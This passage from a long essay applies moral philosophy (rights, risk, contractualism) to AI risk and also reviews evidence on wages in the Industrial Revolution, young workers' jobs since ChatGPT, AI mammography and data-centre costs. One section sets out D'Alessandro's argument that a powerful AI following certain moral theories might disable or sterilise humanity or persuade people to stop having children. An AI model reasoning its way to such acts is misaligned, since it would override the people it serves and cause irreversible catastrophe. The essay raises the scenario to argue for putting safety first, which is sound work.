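The threshold is also hard to set. If a person may kill one to save 1,000 but not to save 999, one more life turns a terrible wrong into a permissible act. Defenders can reply that the threshold is vague, as many moral boundaries are. Accepting a vague threshold seems better than letting a million people die, but it gives little guidance in cases near the threshold.

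### Why risk is difficult for rights

The harms discussed so far have been certain, but most of the harms people fear from AI are not. Nozick admits that risk poses serious problems for theories of rights. If any chance of violating a right counted as violating it, almost every activity would be forbidden, including mining and running railways, which sometimes kill bystanders. But if only certain harm counted, playing Russian roulette on a stranger would be permissible whenever the gun didn't go off.

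Nozick points out that permitting risks up to some limit of expected harm (probability times size) doesn't fit a tradition in which stealing even a penny violates someone's rights. If a death counts as a loss of $10 million, a one-in-a-billion chance of death is an expected loss of one penny. An airport near houses presumably imposes a larger risk than that on its neighbours. Nozick finds it hard to imagine a principled way to set the limit.

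Small risks can also add up when different people impose them. If ten companies each run an independent 1% risk of a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 9.6%, though each company can say its own contribution is small. Nozick thinks banning every such act would be too strict, but then somebody has to decide which to allow. He suggests a society might permit mining and trains because they are valuable enough. This is sensible, but it brings back some of the weighing of benefits against harms that side constraints were supposed to exclude.

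He considers three policies towards a risky act:

| Policy | Main difficulty | Applied to a risk of human extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibit it | Restricts people who might never have hurt anyone | Possible, at the cost of the benefits |
| Allow it if those actually harmed receive compensation | Nobody can compensate the dead | Impossible, with no one left to pay or be paid |
| Allow it if everyone at risk receives compensation | Enormous costs of measuring risks and making payments | Extremely expensive |

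If each death is valued at $10 million, compensating 8.2 billion people for a 1% risk of extinction would require $100,000 each, or $820 trillion in total, several times the world's annual output. People in poor countries might accept less, but only because they need the money more. A company could offer cures and longer lives instead of cash, but it could deliver them only if the gamble succeeded.

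The legal philosopher Charles Fried proposed that people agree to let each other impose normal risks of death, which would be cheaper than paying for each risk. A driver, for example, endangers other people and accepts that they endanger him. Nozick thinks this is less fair than payment, and notes that children who die from such risks never receive a comparable benefit. The arrangement fits AI poorly, since a handful of companies would impose the risk on billions of people who can't impose a similar risk in return.

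Nozick's libertarianism also gives AI companies less support than one might expect. He says that people disadvantaged by a ban on a risky activity, such as an epileptic who is forbidden to drive, can sometimes claim compensation. But he denies that a manufacturer could claim it from neighbours who stop him from using an efficient but very dangerous process.

### Rights against maximising preferences

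The Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas thinks people who build AI are especially likely to overlook rights, because they tend to see rationality as optimisation. In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022), he criticises the computer scientist Stuart Russell for apparently treating it as an axiom that the right act is the one that best satisfies human preferences overall. He asks why, on that view, the Romans shouldn't have fed a few Christians to the lions if enough spectators enjoyed it. He also points out that preferences can be racist or misinformed, or result from people getting used to oppression.

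A utilitarian could refuse to count the spectators' cruelty, and Harsanyi excluded sadistic preferences from his total. A case without cruelty is a stronger example. If fatal experiments on a few prisoners would cure a disease that afflicts millions, the patients' wish to get better would be decent, but the rules of medical research would still forbid the experiments. Tasioulas's claim that rights are strong barriers explains why the size of the total doesn't determine whether the experiments are permissible.

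However, he does not want rights to replace preferences as the single standard. He argues that nobody has a right to many values, including mercy and solidarity, and that these values can conflict with no single best way to combine them. He also cares about how decisions are made. Patients may not mind whether a machine or a doctor diagnoses their cancer, as long as the diagnosis is accurate. But he thinks that using a robot judge would sacrifice something important even if its sentences were less biased, because it can't be accountable to the defendant as a fellow citizen.

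For AI policy, this means that a forecast of large overall benefits can't by itself justify a system. A government would also have to consider whether the system violates anyone's rights and whether people should be making the decisions themselves. Tasioulas gives no method for balancing these concerns, and his view implies that there may not be one. He set aside artificial general intelligence as highly speculative, which looks dated now, but his objection to maximising preferences is stronger against an AI that could actually maximise them.

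### Whether an AI that follows moral rules would be safe

D'Alessandro argues that AI would not necessarily be safe if it were built to follow the same limits that rights place on what people may do to each other. Some of the theories that forbid harm most firmly could lead a powerful AI to conclude that humanity should end.

One route starts from the belief that harms count far more than benefits. Creating a person causes them both pain and pleasure. If causing harm is permissible only when the benefits are vastly greater, and an ordinary life does not meet that standard, having children is wrong. An AI that accepted this might foresee that people would use it to settle other galaxies and create as many as 10³⁸ new lives. Bostrom sees these future lives as a reason to protect humanity, but the AI might decide to disable the roughly 10¹⁰ people alive now to avoid taking part in so many wrongs.

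This AI is trying to minimise its own violations, which is a version of the goal that Nozick distinguished from a side constraint. An AI with a genuine side constraint against attacking people could not disable them, no matter how many future wrongs that would prevent. D'Alessandro discusses a more restrained AI of this sort and suggests that it might still consider painless mass sterilisation permissible. Nozick's ban on aggression would presumably exclude that too. Persuasion is harder to exclude. A superhumanly convincing AI might talk people into having no more children without using force or lying, and many theories of rights would give no clear grounds for objecting.

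Theories that rule out adding up harms have a different weakness. Some of Taurek's followers would use a lottery to decide whether to save a few people or many, weighted by the number of people in each group. D'Alessandro applies this lottery to a choice between human extinction and the death of half the population, and it would leave a one-in-three chance of extinction.

Developers could add an absolute rule against causing catastrophes, but they would face the problem Nozick raised about risk. An AI forbidden to take any chance of causing serious harm couldn't do anything. If it may take chances below some limit, it still can't determine from the rule alone which of two forbidden acts is worse, even when one would kill a thousand people and the other would kill everyone.

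D'Alessandro's argument concerns what moral theories imply, and he reports no experiments on real systems. The danger also depends on an AI following a theory to conclusions that most people would take as evidence that the theory was wrong. He does not reject teaching AIs morality, but he recommends putting safety first when the two conflict and a catastrophe is possible, partly because nobody could reverse human extinction if the AI's morality were mistaken.

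In *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic relies mainly on broad principles and judgement but adds "hard constraints" for a few especially dangerous kinds of behaviour. The company warns that rigid rules can work badly in situations nobody anticipated. If an AI treats such a constraint as Nozick would, it will refuse to help build a weapon, but it will not seize control of a laboratory to stop someone else from building one. That makes the AI itself less dangerous, but the AI may do nothing in some cases where breaking the rule would save many lives.

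## Policies that must be justified to each person

Rights forbid certain ways of treating people, but they leave many choices open. If a government can afford only one of two medical programmes, neither choice violates anyone's right not to be killed, yet people will die whom the other programme would have saved. Some philosophers try to settle such choices by asking whether the government could justify its decision to each person it affects, rather than by adding up welfare.

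### Comparing complaints one at a time

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, describes someone with a small supply of a life-saving drug. One patient, David, needs all of it, while five others need only a fifth each. Most people would save the five, but Taurek would toss a coin to give all six an even chance. He finds it hard to understand why five deaths should be a greater evil than one, since each of the five would lose one life, as David would. Nobody suffers all five deaths, just as nobody in a crowd of people with mild headaches has a migraine.

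He also doubts that people really believe in a duty to save the greater number, since few would object if the owner gave David the whole dose because he was a friend. In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) examines a similar argument about a choice between one stranger's life and another's arm. It holds that the man whose arm is at stake may save it instead of the other's life, and that if everyone else's duty must be the same as his, nobody has a duty to save the life. Parfit questions whether the duties must be the same, because a man may care specially about his own arm while a bystander has no such reason to favour it.

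In *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, Lawlor thinks the debate offers a false choice between counting numbers and valuing equal chances. T. M. Scanlon also tried to find a way between them in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), which defends contractualism. On this view, an act is wrong if it is forbidden by principles that no one could reasonably reject. People can object to a principle only because of what it would do to them, and they can't reasonably reject it if every alternative would burden someone else much more. In practice, this usually means comparing individual complaints one at a time and choosing the policy that leaves the strongest complaint as weak as possible.

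In Scanlon's best-known example, Jones has had an accident in a television station's transmitter room and is receiving agonising electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. If enough people are watching, their total annoyance will exceed his pain. But no single viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as his, so the station must rescue him however many people are watching. The same reasoning rules out the technology in the example of a million people, no matter how many would gain from it.

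If each complaint were considered only on its own, however, five deaths would be no worse than one, and Scanlon would again have to let a coin decide whom to save. He answers with a tie-breaking argument. Suppose a rescuer can save either Ann or Bob. Their complaints are equal, so the rescuer may toss a coin. Now suppose Carol is stranded with Bob, and the rescuer could save them both. If the rescuer still tosses a coin, Carol can object that her presence has made no difference, as if her life had no value. Scanlon thinks her complaint should break the tie, so the rescuer should save Bob and Carol.

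Michael Otsuka objected in 2000 that Carol's complaint alone only equals Ann's. It favors saving Bob and Carol only when combined with Bob's complaint, which looks like the adding up that Scanlon wanted to avoid. Taurek could also reply that the coin toss does take account of Carol, because it gives her an even chance of rescue. Iwao Hirose instead argued that saving Ann is as good as saving Bob, and saving Bob and Carol is better than saving Bob alone, so saving Bob and Carol is better than saving Ann. This is convincing, but it depends on ranking outcomes as better or worse, which Scanlon's theory was supposed to do without.

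### When smaller complaints may add up

Breaking ties helps only when the complaints are equally strong. Suppose a hospital can save either one person from death or a hundred people from paralysis. Death is worse than paralysis, so there is no tie to break. Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, notes that Scanlon's approach seems to require saving the one person, a conclusion most people would reject.

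Limited aggregation is meant to give the expected answer in both the hospital and the transmitter room. It lets many small claims outweigh a large one only if they are close enough to it in seriousness. Alex Voorhoeve suggested a way to tell what is close enough, which Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, calls the sacrifice test. It relies on the idea that people may give their own interests some extra weight, but only up to a point. A person may refuse to become paralysed to save a stranger's life, so claims about paralysis can count against a claim about death. Claims about sore throats can't, because a person may not refuse to get a sore throat to save a life.

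Taurek and Voorhoeve both start from how far people may favor their own interests. Taurek concludes that strangers have no duty to save the greater number. Voorhoeve uses the idea only to decide which claims count, and then adds those claims up. In the example of a million people, a gain of 1 unit is presumably too small to count against a loss of 500. But if each winner gained 100 units, and a person may refuse to give up 100 to spare a stranger a loss of 500, Voorhoeve's view would allow the technology.

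The main difficulty is that the view can rank options in a circle, so that whichever one the hospital chooses, another is better. Suppose the hospital can prevent one death, the loss of a thousand legs or the loss of a million little fingers. A person may refuse to give up a leg to save a stranger's life, so lost legs count against the death, and a thousand of them outweigh it. A person probably may refuse to give up a finger to save a stranger's leg, so a million fingers outweigh a thousand legs. But a person must give up a finger to save a life, so the death outweighs any number of fingers.

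Defenders can say that fingers stop counting when a life is at stake, so the hospital should save the legs. The choice between legs and fingers then depends on whether the hospital could also prevent a death, even though it isn't going to. That is odd, but it may be easier to accept than leaving Jones in agony for the sake of a football match.

### Judging risk before or after the outcome

Now suppose nobody knows in advance who the technology's 1,000 victims will be, and each of the million people runs the same risk. Each person has a 99.9% chance of gaining 1 unit and a 0.1% chance of losing 500, so each expects to gain 0.999 − 0.5 = 0.499 units. If complaints are judged ex ante, by people's prospects before the outcome is known, nobody has a complaint against the technology, and everyone has a complaint of 0.499 units against a ban.

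The same technology fails when judged ex post, by how people end up. There will certainly be 1,000 victims, though nobody can say who they will be. Each will have a complaint of 500, while the strongest complaint on the other side is still 1.

Frick's *Contractualism and social risk* (2015) is the leading defence of the ex ante view. In his main example, which Suikkanen recounts, a virus will kill a million children unless a government vaccinates them. One vaccine saves them all but paralyses one leg of every child. The other protects children completely when it works, but each child has a 1 in 1,000 chance that it fails and they die. About a thousand children will die if the government chooses this riskier vaccine. Their complaints are stronger than any complaint about a paralysed leg, so the ex post view favours the vaccine that paralyses. Frick thinks the government should choose the riskier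 one.

His argument starts with one child, Clara. If she were the only patient, the risky vaccine would clearly be the better choice for her. He then adds a second child in the same position, then a third. Giving the vaccine to one child takes nothing from another, so it is hard to see how vaccinating them all could become wrong once there are a million children. The ex post view would also seem to forbid aviation and large building projects, since both are sure to kill someone eventually.

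Scanlon originally preferred the ex post view, although he has since moved to the ex ante one. He worried about rules that are in everyone's interest until somebody has to suffer under them, such as a rule that could improve everyone's prospects by letting doctors experiment on a few people chosen at random. Frick replies with a decomposition test, under which each step of a policy must be justifiable to each person when it is taken. Doctors could not justify the experiment to the person they were about to experiment on. The vaccine passes because nobody has to do anything further to the children who die. By the same test, if a company released an AI system and then discovered which users the system was harming, it could not defend itself by pointing out that everyone had once faced the same risk.

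The ex ante view has a harder problem with statistical victims, people who will certainly be harmed but whom nobody can yet identify. Sophia Reibetanz Moreau imagines a field with one unexploded mine, where a hundred labourers are about to start work. The only person who can clear the mine will catch pneumonia if she goes out. The mine will do ten times as much harm as the pneumonia, but each labourer has only a 1% chance of meeting it, so each has a complaint one-tenth as strong as hers. The ex ante view therefore allows her to stay inside, even though one labourer will certainly be maimed.

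Under the ex ante view, adding more people at the same risk does not change what should be done. In another of Frick's cases, a collapsed shaft has trapped a miner called Gareth. The money needed to rescue him could instead reduce the other miners' risk of death from 3% to 1%. With 100 other miners, the safety work would save two lives on average. With a million, it would save 20,000. Gareth's complaint is stronger than any other miner's in both cases, so the ex ante view requires his rescue in both. Frick accepts that letting 20,000 people die would be wrong, and concludes that what people owe to each individual is only one part of morality. This is sensible, but it means deciding the largest cases by something like total welfare.

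### One man's leg and forty million small risks

Otsuka devised a series of cases to test which view is right. A comet is bringing a deadly pathogen to the United States. The government can stop it either by a method that makes Bob Johnson of Florida lose a leg or by one that gives each of forty million Californians a 1 in 40 million chance of death. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, adds a final case, in which either all the Californians die or none do. The expected number of deaths in California is one in every case. The last three columns of the table show who is protected under each view.

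| Case | What decides who dies | Usual ex ante view | Ex post view | Objective ex ante view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dust | A genetic trait that one unidentified Californian already has | Bob | The Californian | The Californian |
| Wheel | Chance, which kills exactly one person | Bob | The Californian | Bob |
| Guns | Chance, separately for each person | Bob | Probably the Californians | Bob |
| Gas | Chance, which kills everyone or no one | Bob | Bob | Bob |

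Otsuka would take Bob's leg in the first two cases, because a real person will otherwise die and it shouldn't matter that nobody knows who. With the guns, the chance that at least one Californian dies is 63%. Someone who judges ex post can discount the worst-off person's complaint about dying to 63% of its full strength, and it would probably still outweigh Bob's complaint about losing a leg. But with the gas, even the worst-off Californian has only a 1 in 40 million chance of dying. Protecting the Californians in that case would require adding up millions of tiny complaints, as in the transmitter room.

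Steuwer defends a compromise, the objective ex ante view, which distinguishes real chance from ignorance. In the dust case, one Californian is already doomed and has a full complaint against the policy. In the wheel case, nobody is doomed until the wheel spins, and the victim had an excellent chance of survival. Steuwer illustrates the difference with a possibly untrue story about a Second World War air base where only a quarter of pilots survived their missions. Loading the planes with more bombs and less fuel would have let half the pilots stay at home, but the other half would have had no way back. The plan would have doubled each pilot's chance of survival before the draw, but the base rejected it, Steuwer thinks because it would have sent men to certain death.

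His strongest argument against judging ex post concerns polluted water that will cause every Californian to lose a little finger. A chemical would prevent this but has a 1 in 40 million chance of killing each person. If the state decides, someone will probably die, so the chemical is forbidden on the ex post view. If Santa Barbara County decides for its 450,000 residents, the chance of a death is only about 1%, and the chemical may be acceptable. Every county could then approve the chemical even though the state may not, with the same effect on everyone.

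The compromise has its own odd result when a vaccine kills one person in a million. On the objective ex ante view, the deaths are bad luck if the cause is a random mutation, but if the cause is an inherited trait, the vaccine dooms particular people. Steuwer accepts this, though it would be difficult to explain to the victims' families, who can't see the difference and probably wouldn't care about it. He also accepts that if the wheel killed ten Californians instead of one, the government should still spare Bob's leg, although he allows an exception when the number of deaths is high enough.

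Suikkanen proposes a different compromise. He judges policies ex post but lets people complain about the risks they faced as well as the harms they suffered. For example, someone who drives home drunk without hitting anyone has still wronged the people on the road. In the vaccine example, a child with a paralysed leg can complain about the paralysis and about having been certain to suffer it. A child who dies can complain about dying and about having faced a 1 in 1,000 risk of death.

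This gives the answer Frick wanted only if risk counts heavily. Suppose death is a harm of 100 and a paralysed leg a harm of 20, and that a risk counts as its probability times the harm. The paralysed child's complaint is then 20 + 20 = 40, and the dead child's is 100 + 0.1 = 100.1. For the paralysed child to have the stronger complaint, risks would have to count for more than four times their probability times the harm. Suikkanen points out that we can set the weight of risk to match whatever verdicts seem right. He presents this as an advantage, but it means his view can't guide anyone who doesn't already know the right verdict.

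### Compensation for victims

Defenders of the ex ante view sometimes say that people harmed by a permitted risk should at least receive compensation. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, argues that the view can't justify this compensation. His example is Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but lives under a flight path. Ten million people are in his position, and each has a 1 in a million chance of injury from falling debris. Debris hits Jeb, and he loses an arm.

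Suppose $500,000 would make up for the injury. The airlines could promise that sum to every victim, or pay all ten million people 50 cents beforehand and nothing afterwards. Either plan costs about $5 million and is worth 50 cents to each person in advance. Someone who cares only about expected value has no reason to prefer the promise, and would give it up for a dollar. But if Jeb did so and then lost his arm, it would be callous to tell him that the dollar was his compensation.

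People who dislike risk would prefer the promise at equal cost, but Endörfer answers that a slightly larger payment would change their minds, which is probably right for a risk this small. He also considers the reply that everyone has a duty to help the injured. He argues that if the duty covers only an ambulance, Jeb is still far worse off than he needs to be. If it covers his whole loss, the ex post view would permit air travel too, and the ex ante view loses its main advantage. This second point is too strong, because nobody can compensate a child whom a vaccine has failed to save, so the two views would still disagree about Frick's case.

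Compensation makes the ex post view less restrictive. Kaldor's test requires only that the winners be able to compensate the losers. If they actually did so in the example of a million people, nobody would have a complaint. Endörfer is willing to accept severe limits on activities that cause deaths, perhaps including a ban on flight paths over homes, unless the activity prevents more deaths than it causes. He would let ambulances break the speed limit for that reason. An AI company could compensate people for lost income, but only a benefit as serious as survival could justify a system that was sure to kill some of them.

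### When everyone loses together

With most social risks, some people benefit and survive. Air travel, for example, gets passengers to their destinations but kills a few people on the ground, who could object that others gained from the risk that killed them. If AI caused human extinction, nobody would survive to benefit. As with the gas in California, everyone would have the same complaint, their own death discounted by its improbability, and judging the risk ex ante or ex post would make no difference.

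Under contractualism, extinction therefore matters less than many people would expect. No one's complaint is stronger because billions of others would also die or because humanity would end. But the risks people discuss for AI are far larger than 1 in 40 million. A 5% chance of death gives anybody a serious complaint, and a company imposing that risk would need to offer each person something very valuable in return.

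How much a person could gain from superintelligence depends greatly on their age and health. In Bostrom's model, an immediate launch is best for someone with ten years left to live, while a delay is best for someone with sixty. Suppose launching now has a 10% chance of killing everyone, launching in ten years has a 2% chance, and success gives everyone then alive a very long life. Waiting raises a healthy child's chance of that life from 90% to nearly 98%, but reduces the chance for a patient with a year to live from 90% to zero.

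Waiting is better for almost everyone. But the patient's complaint against waiting amounts to 90 percentage points, and each child's complaint against launching now to 8. If complaints can only be compared one at a time, a single dying patient's complaint could justify exposing billions of children to the extra risk. This repeats Gareth's case on a much larger scale, and the result is even harder to believe.

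Limited aggregation avoids it. A person may refuse to run an 8% risk of death to save a stranger, so the children's complaints count against the patient's complaint, and billions of them together outweigh it. A contractualist could also argue that losing an ordinary childhood and adulthood is worse than missing extra centuries. Anyone whom the new medicine would never reach has a strong complaint against launching at all, because they would bear the risk and gain nothing.

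### Small reductions in a catastrophic risk

If waiting made the launch only slightly safer, limited aggregation would not protect the children. Curran shows this with a philanthropist, Arthur, who can either pay for treatment that will save ten dying patients or fund AI safety research. The research would reduce the risk of a fatal catastrophe in a country of 100 million people from 1 in a million to 1 in 2 million. It would save 50 lives on average, five times as many as the treatment.

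Each citizen's chance of death would fall by only 1 in 2 million, so the patients' complaints are far stronger when judged ex ante. The citizens' complaints also fail the sacrifice test. Someone who sees a child choking across the road must cross to help, despite a tiny chance of being killed by a car. A complaint about such a small risk therefore can't count against near-certain death, however many people share the complaint.

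An AI catastrophe would kill all 100 million citizens or none of them, so the research will almost certainly save nobody, and the ex post view does not favour it. It would if each citizen's risk were independent, because Arthur could then expect to save about 50 people. Curran concludes that Arthur must treat the patients on either view, with or without limited aggregation.

Her argument depends on how much the research changes the risk, not on how large the risk was initially. It applies to a donor whose money makes a tiny difference, but not to a government that could reduce the risk by several percentage points. The conclusion is uncomfortable even for donors, because many small contributions can add up to a large reduction, and each donor could use her reasoning to refuse to give.

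In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran takes up a similar objection. In the example, a volcano has a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing all ten million people in a city. An engineering project would protect them, but the money could instead cure one dying man, Donald. The project would save 5,000 lives on average, and most people think a government may choose it. But comparing complaints seems to require curing Donald.

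She replies, first, that governments should judge whole programmes. Protecting one city will probably save nobody, but a programme that protects many cities will almost certainly save someone eventually. Second, some methods are known to work, such as designing buildings to withstand earthquakes, so they will save lives whenever a disaster comes. She admits that the first reply would let officials justify a useless project by attaching it to a good programme. It also fails to justify a programme with, say, a 70% chance of saving lives, unless contractualists accept limited aggregation. AI safety research could be justified as a programme if the whole field substantially reduced the danger. That is less certain than the benefit of earthquake-resistant buildings, because nobody has yet had to control a superintelligence.

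### Future people and faster progress

Curran thinks most attempts to help people in the distant future fail for the same reason as Arthur's research. She assumes that future people's complaints count as much as anyone's and sets aside the non-identity problem. Even so, hardly anything we do now can noticeably improve a particular future person's prospects, because the effects of our actions are so uncertain after thousands of years. There may be a quadrillion such people, but their number matters only if we add their complaints together. Bostrom's argument that a tiny reduction in existential risk is worth almost any sacrifice depends on adding them.

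The same reasoning weakens the case for speeding up progress. Paying for research, health care and schools now may quite reliably make later generations richer and healthier. But Curran notes that if this brings progress forward by five years, each person's life will probably be only slightly better. The total benefit could be enormous, but each beneficiary has a weak claim, like each viewer of the football match. On this view, the small gains of future generations could not justify faster progress to someone who would lose their health because of it.

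Curran recognises that some readers will take this as a reason to reject contractualism. She suspects that no moral theory can consistently protect one person from a crowd with trivial interests and also permit spending on unlikely catastrophes. Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, argues from a rights-based view that distant future people already have some moral status, as "expected persons", and at least some rights. That would give them a stronger standing than many critics allow. But Curran already grants that their complaints are as good as anyone's. Her difficulty is that people alive today can do so little for each of them.

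## Whether the gains from AI reach those who bear the costs

If the winners from a new technology compensated the losers, the main positions would differ much less, because total welfare would rise just as much and nobody would be left with a complaint. How much the philosophical dispute matters in practice therefore depends on whether winners do compensate losers, or the gains reach them in some other way.

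### Wages in the Industrial Revolution

The best-known evidence comes from Britain. In *Engels' pause*, the economic historian Robert Allen (2009) compared output per worker with the real wage, meaning what a worker's pay could buy. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46% and the real wage by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%. Allen named the first period "Engels' pause" after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845. On these figures, real wages did not grow at all from 1800 to 1830. The share of national income going to profits rose from about 20% in the late 18th century to over 40% by the middle of the 19th.

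Allen argues that wages lagged behind productivity at first because the new inventions required a great deal of capital, and the savings to pay for it came from property owners. Profits had to rise before the economy could build enough machines, railways and houses. Once it had, wages began to rise in line with productivity. He concludes that wages could not have kept up with productivity from the start. If he is right, workers in effect gave up higher wages to fund investment in factories that the owners kept.

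Other economic historians dispute the figures. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, corrects the growth of output per worker and lists several rival estimates of wages:

| Measure, 1780 to 1840 | Increase |
|---|---|
| Output per worker, as Allen gives it | 46% |
| Output per worker, as Crafts corrects it | 39% |
| Real wages, Feinstein's series | 12% |
| Real wages, with Allen's own cost-of-living index | 18% |
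| Real wages, Humphries and Weisdorf's series | 35% |
| Real wages, Clark's series | 46.5% |

If Gregory Clark's figures are right, wages grew at least as fast as output, and there is hardly any injustice to explain. Allen replies that Clark's price index is in some respects worse than the one it replaced, and that wages stall for part of the period even with Clark's index. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer the two higher wage series, but he thinks Allen exaggerates the shift towards profits. He estimates that labour's share of national income hardly changed and that profits grew mainly at the expense of landlords.

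Wages could lag behind output while labour's share of income stayed the same because the two comparisons use different prices. Labour's share depends on wages relative to the price of everything Britain produced, including cotton cloth, which was rapidly getting cheaper and which Britain exported in huge quantities. Workers' living standards depended on the price of what they bought, much of which was food, so a steady share of income could buy them less than the growth in output would suggest.

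Crafts also defends the slow rise in wages. Population was growing by more than 1% a year, over twice the rate the earlier economy could have sustained without wages falling. He calculates that in that economy the extra people would have cut real wages by about 25% by 1820. On this argument, even during the pause the average worker was better off than they would have been without industrialisation.

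### The handloom weavers

Some people did far worse than the average. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) reports that the weekly pay of weavers who made cotton cloth on handlooms at home fell from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820, and that its buying power more than halved. There were about 240,000 of these weavers by 1820, while the new weaving factories employed only about 11,000 people.

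An earlier wave of machines had turned out much better. When spinning moved into factories in the late 18th century, cheap yarn created well-paid work for weavers, and many former spinners took it up. The economist David Ricardo may have had that experience in mind when he told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour, a view he had abandoned by 1821.

Acemoglu and Johnson think two things determine whether gains spread. Technology has to create new tasks for people as well as take over old ones. Railways and heavy industry later did this, creating jobs in design, repair and clerical work. Workers also need enough power to claim a share. Before 1832 less than 10% of British men could vote, and the law prevented workers from bargaining collectively. Wages and conditions improved after about 1850, as unions grew stronger and more men gained the vote.

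They regard the direction of technology as a choice, whereas Allen thinks growth itself required high profits. The difference matters morally because it is easier to excuse a loss that nobody could have prevented. Allen's model fits the timing of the pause without including votes or unions. But it treats labour as a single group, so it can't explain why weavers suffered so much more than others, and it doesn't show that Britain could not have helped them.

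A weaver who was 20 in 1800 was 60 by 1840, and he could accept every figure about later growth and still object that none of it came to him. Higher wages for his grandchildren might have pleased him, but they came too late to help him buy food in 1820. Later generations could not repay him, as Rawls said, but the mill owners and the people who bought cheap cloth were alive at the same time and could have paid him something. Weavers did ask for help, and in 1808 the Commons rejected a bill to give them a minimum wage.

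He could hardly claim that nobody should ever have used a power loom, since his own good wages in the 1790s came from machines that had put spinners out of work. Cheap cloth also helped people as poor as he was. But he could reasonably object that he bore so much of the cost and that those who gained did so little for him.

### Young workers since ChatGPT

Evidence about AI covers only the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) is the most discussed study of its effect on jobs. It used payroll records from ADP, which processes wages for American employers, and ranked occupations by how exposed their tasks are to AI. The November 2025 version found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed ones, after adjusting for changes affecting whole firms.

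The update by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) follows between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month up to June 2026 and uses a simpler measure. Among 22-to-25-year-olds, employment fell by about 11% after November 2022 in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI, and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. If employment in the exposed occupations had grown as fast as in the others, they would now have about 110 young workers for every 100 they had in November 2022. They have about 89, which is 19% fewer. The same measure gave a shortfall of 15% in July 2025.

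Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%. Employment among young workers fell because employers hired fewer of them, not because of dismissals. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where they mostly use it as an aid.

Brynjolfsson and his colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the decline. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and adjusting for education shrinks the gap between the most and least exposed fifths from about 18 percentage points to 9. Some of the divergence also began before ChatGPT, and it is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records, which overrepresent large firms. But the gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which makes expensive borrowing a less likely explanation.

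Some other American evidence is consistent with this. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, finds that unemployment has risen more in occupations more exposed to AI, especially among the young, because people take longer to find work. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report an estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend implies. The researchers who made the estimate say that higher interest rates and excessive hiring during the pandemic may explain part of the shortfall.

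Several studies find that AI has had little or no effect on jobs or pay. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they could rule out an average effect larger than 2% on either. They found the same decline in early-career jobs as in America, but it was no larger in workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in American graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reports that the mix of occupations stayed stable over ChatGPT's first 33 months. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that an October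 2026 analysis by the Yale Budget Lab also found no clear effect.

These results conflict less than they seem to. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but now works in a shop is employed, so Fairlie and Wu would not count her as a loss, while Brynjolfsson and his colleagues would count one fewer young programmer. The Danish result is harder to reconcile with AI being the cause, but the Danish records stop in December 2024, when AI systems were much weaker. A minority of young people have probably lost opportunities, but nobody yet knows how much of this AI caused.

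Some workers have done well. The earnings of Danish chatbot users who changed occupation grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers, though these users may have been unusually ambitious to begin with.

### Patients, neighbours and people who buy phones

Women at risk of breast cancer receive one of the best-documented benefits of AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. Radiologists working with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists working without it, and did not raise more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference could be due to chance. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI cut the work of reading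 scans by 44%.

A woman whose cancer is found in time may gain more than any young programmer has lost. Sweden offers screening to every woman between 40 and 74, so women don't have to be rich to benefit. But the gain goes to Swedish patients and doesn't help an American graduate who can't find work.

Other people bear costs without having chosen to use AI. Data centres use a lot of electricity, and they share the grid with households. PJM, which runs the grid for about 67 million people in the eastern United States, holds auctions to pay power stations for being available. The auction for the year from June 2025 cost $14.7 billion, up from $2.2 billion the year before. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the cost to existing and expected data centres, and utilities pass such costs on to their customers.

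Data centres do not always raise electricity bills. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that between 2019 and 2024, electricity prices tended to rise less in American states where demand grew faster, because more customers shared the fixed costs of the grid. The effect on households seems to depend on how much spare capacity the grid has and who pays for new power lines and power stations.

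The effects on land are even more uneven. In Prince William County, Virginia, developers planned data centres on about 2,100 acres beside a Civil War battlefield. Landowners who agreed to sell stood to make fortunes, while neighbours who stayed faced noise, power lines and years of construction. Some neighbours sued, and in August 2025 a judge voided the project's approval because the county had not given proper public notice. The developers appealed.

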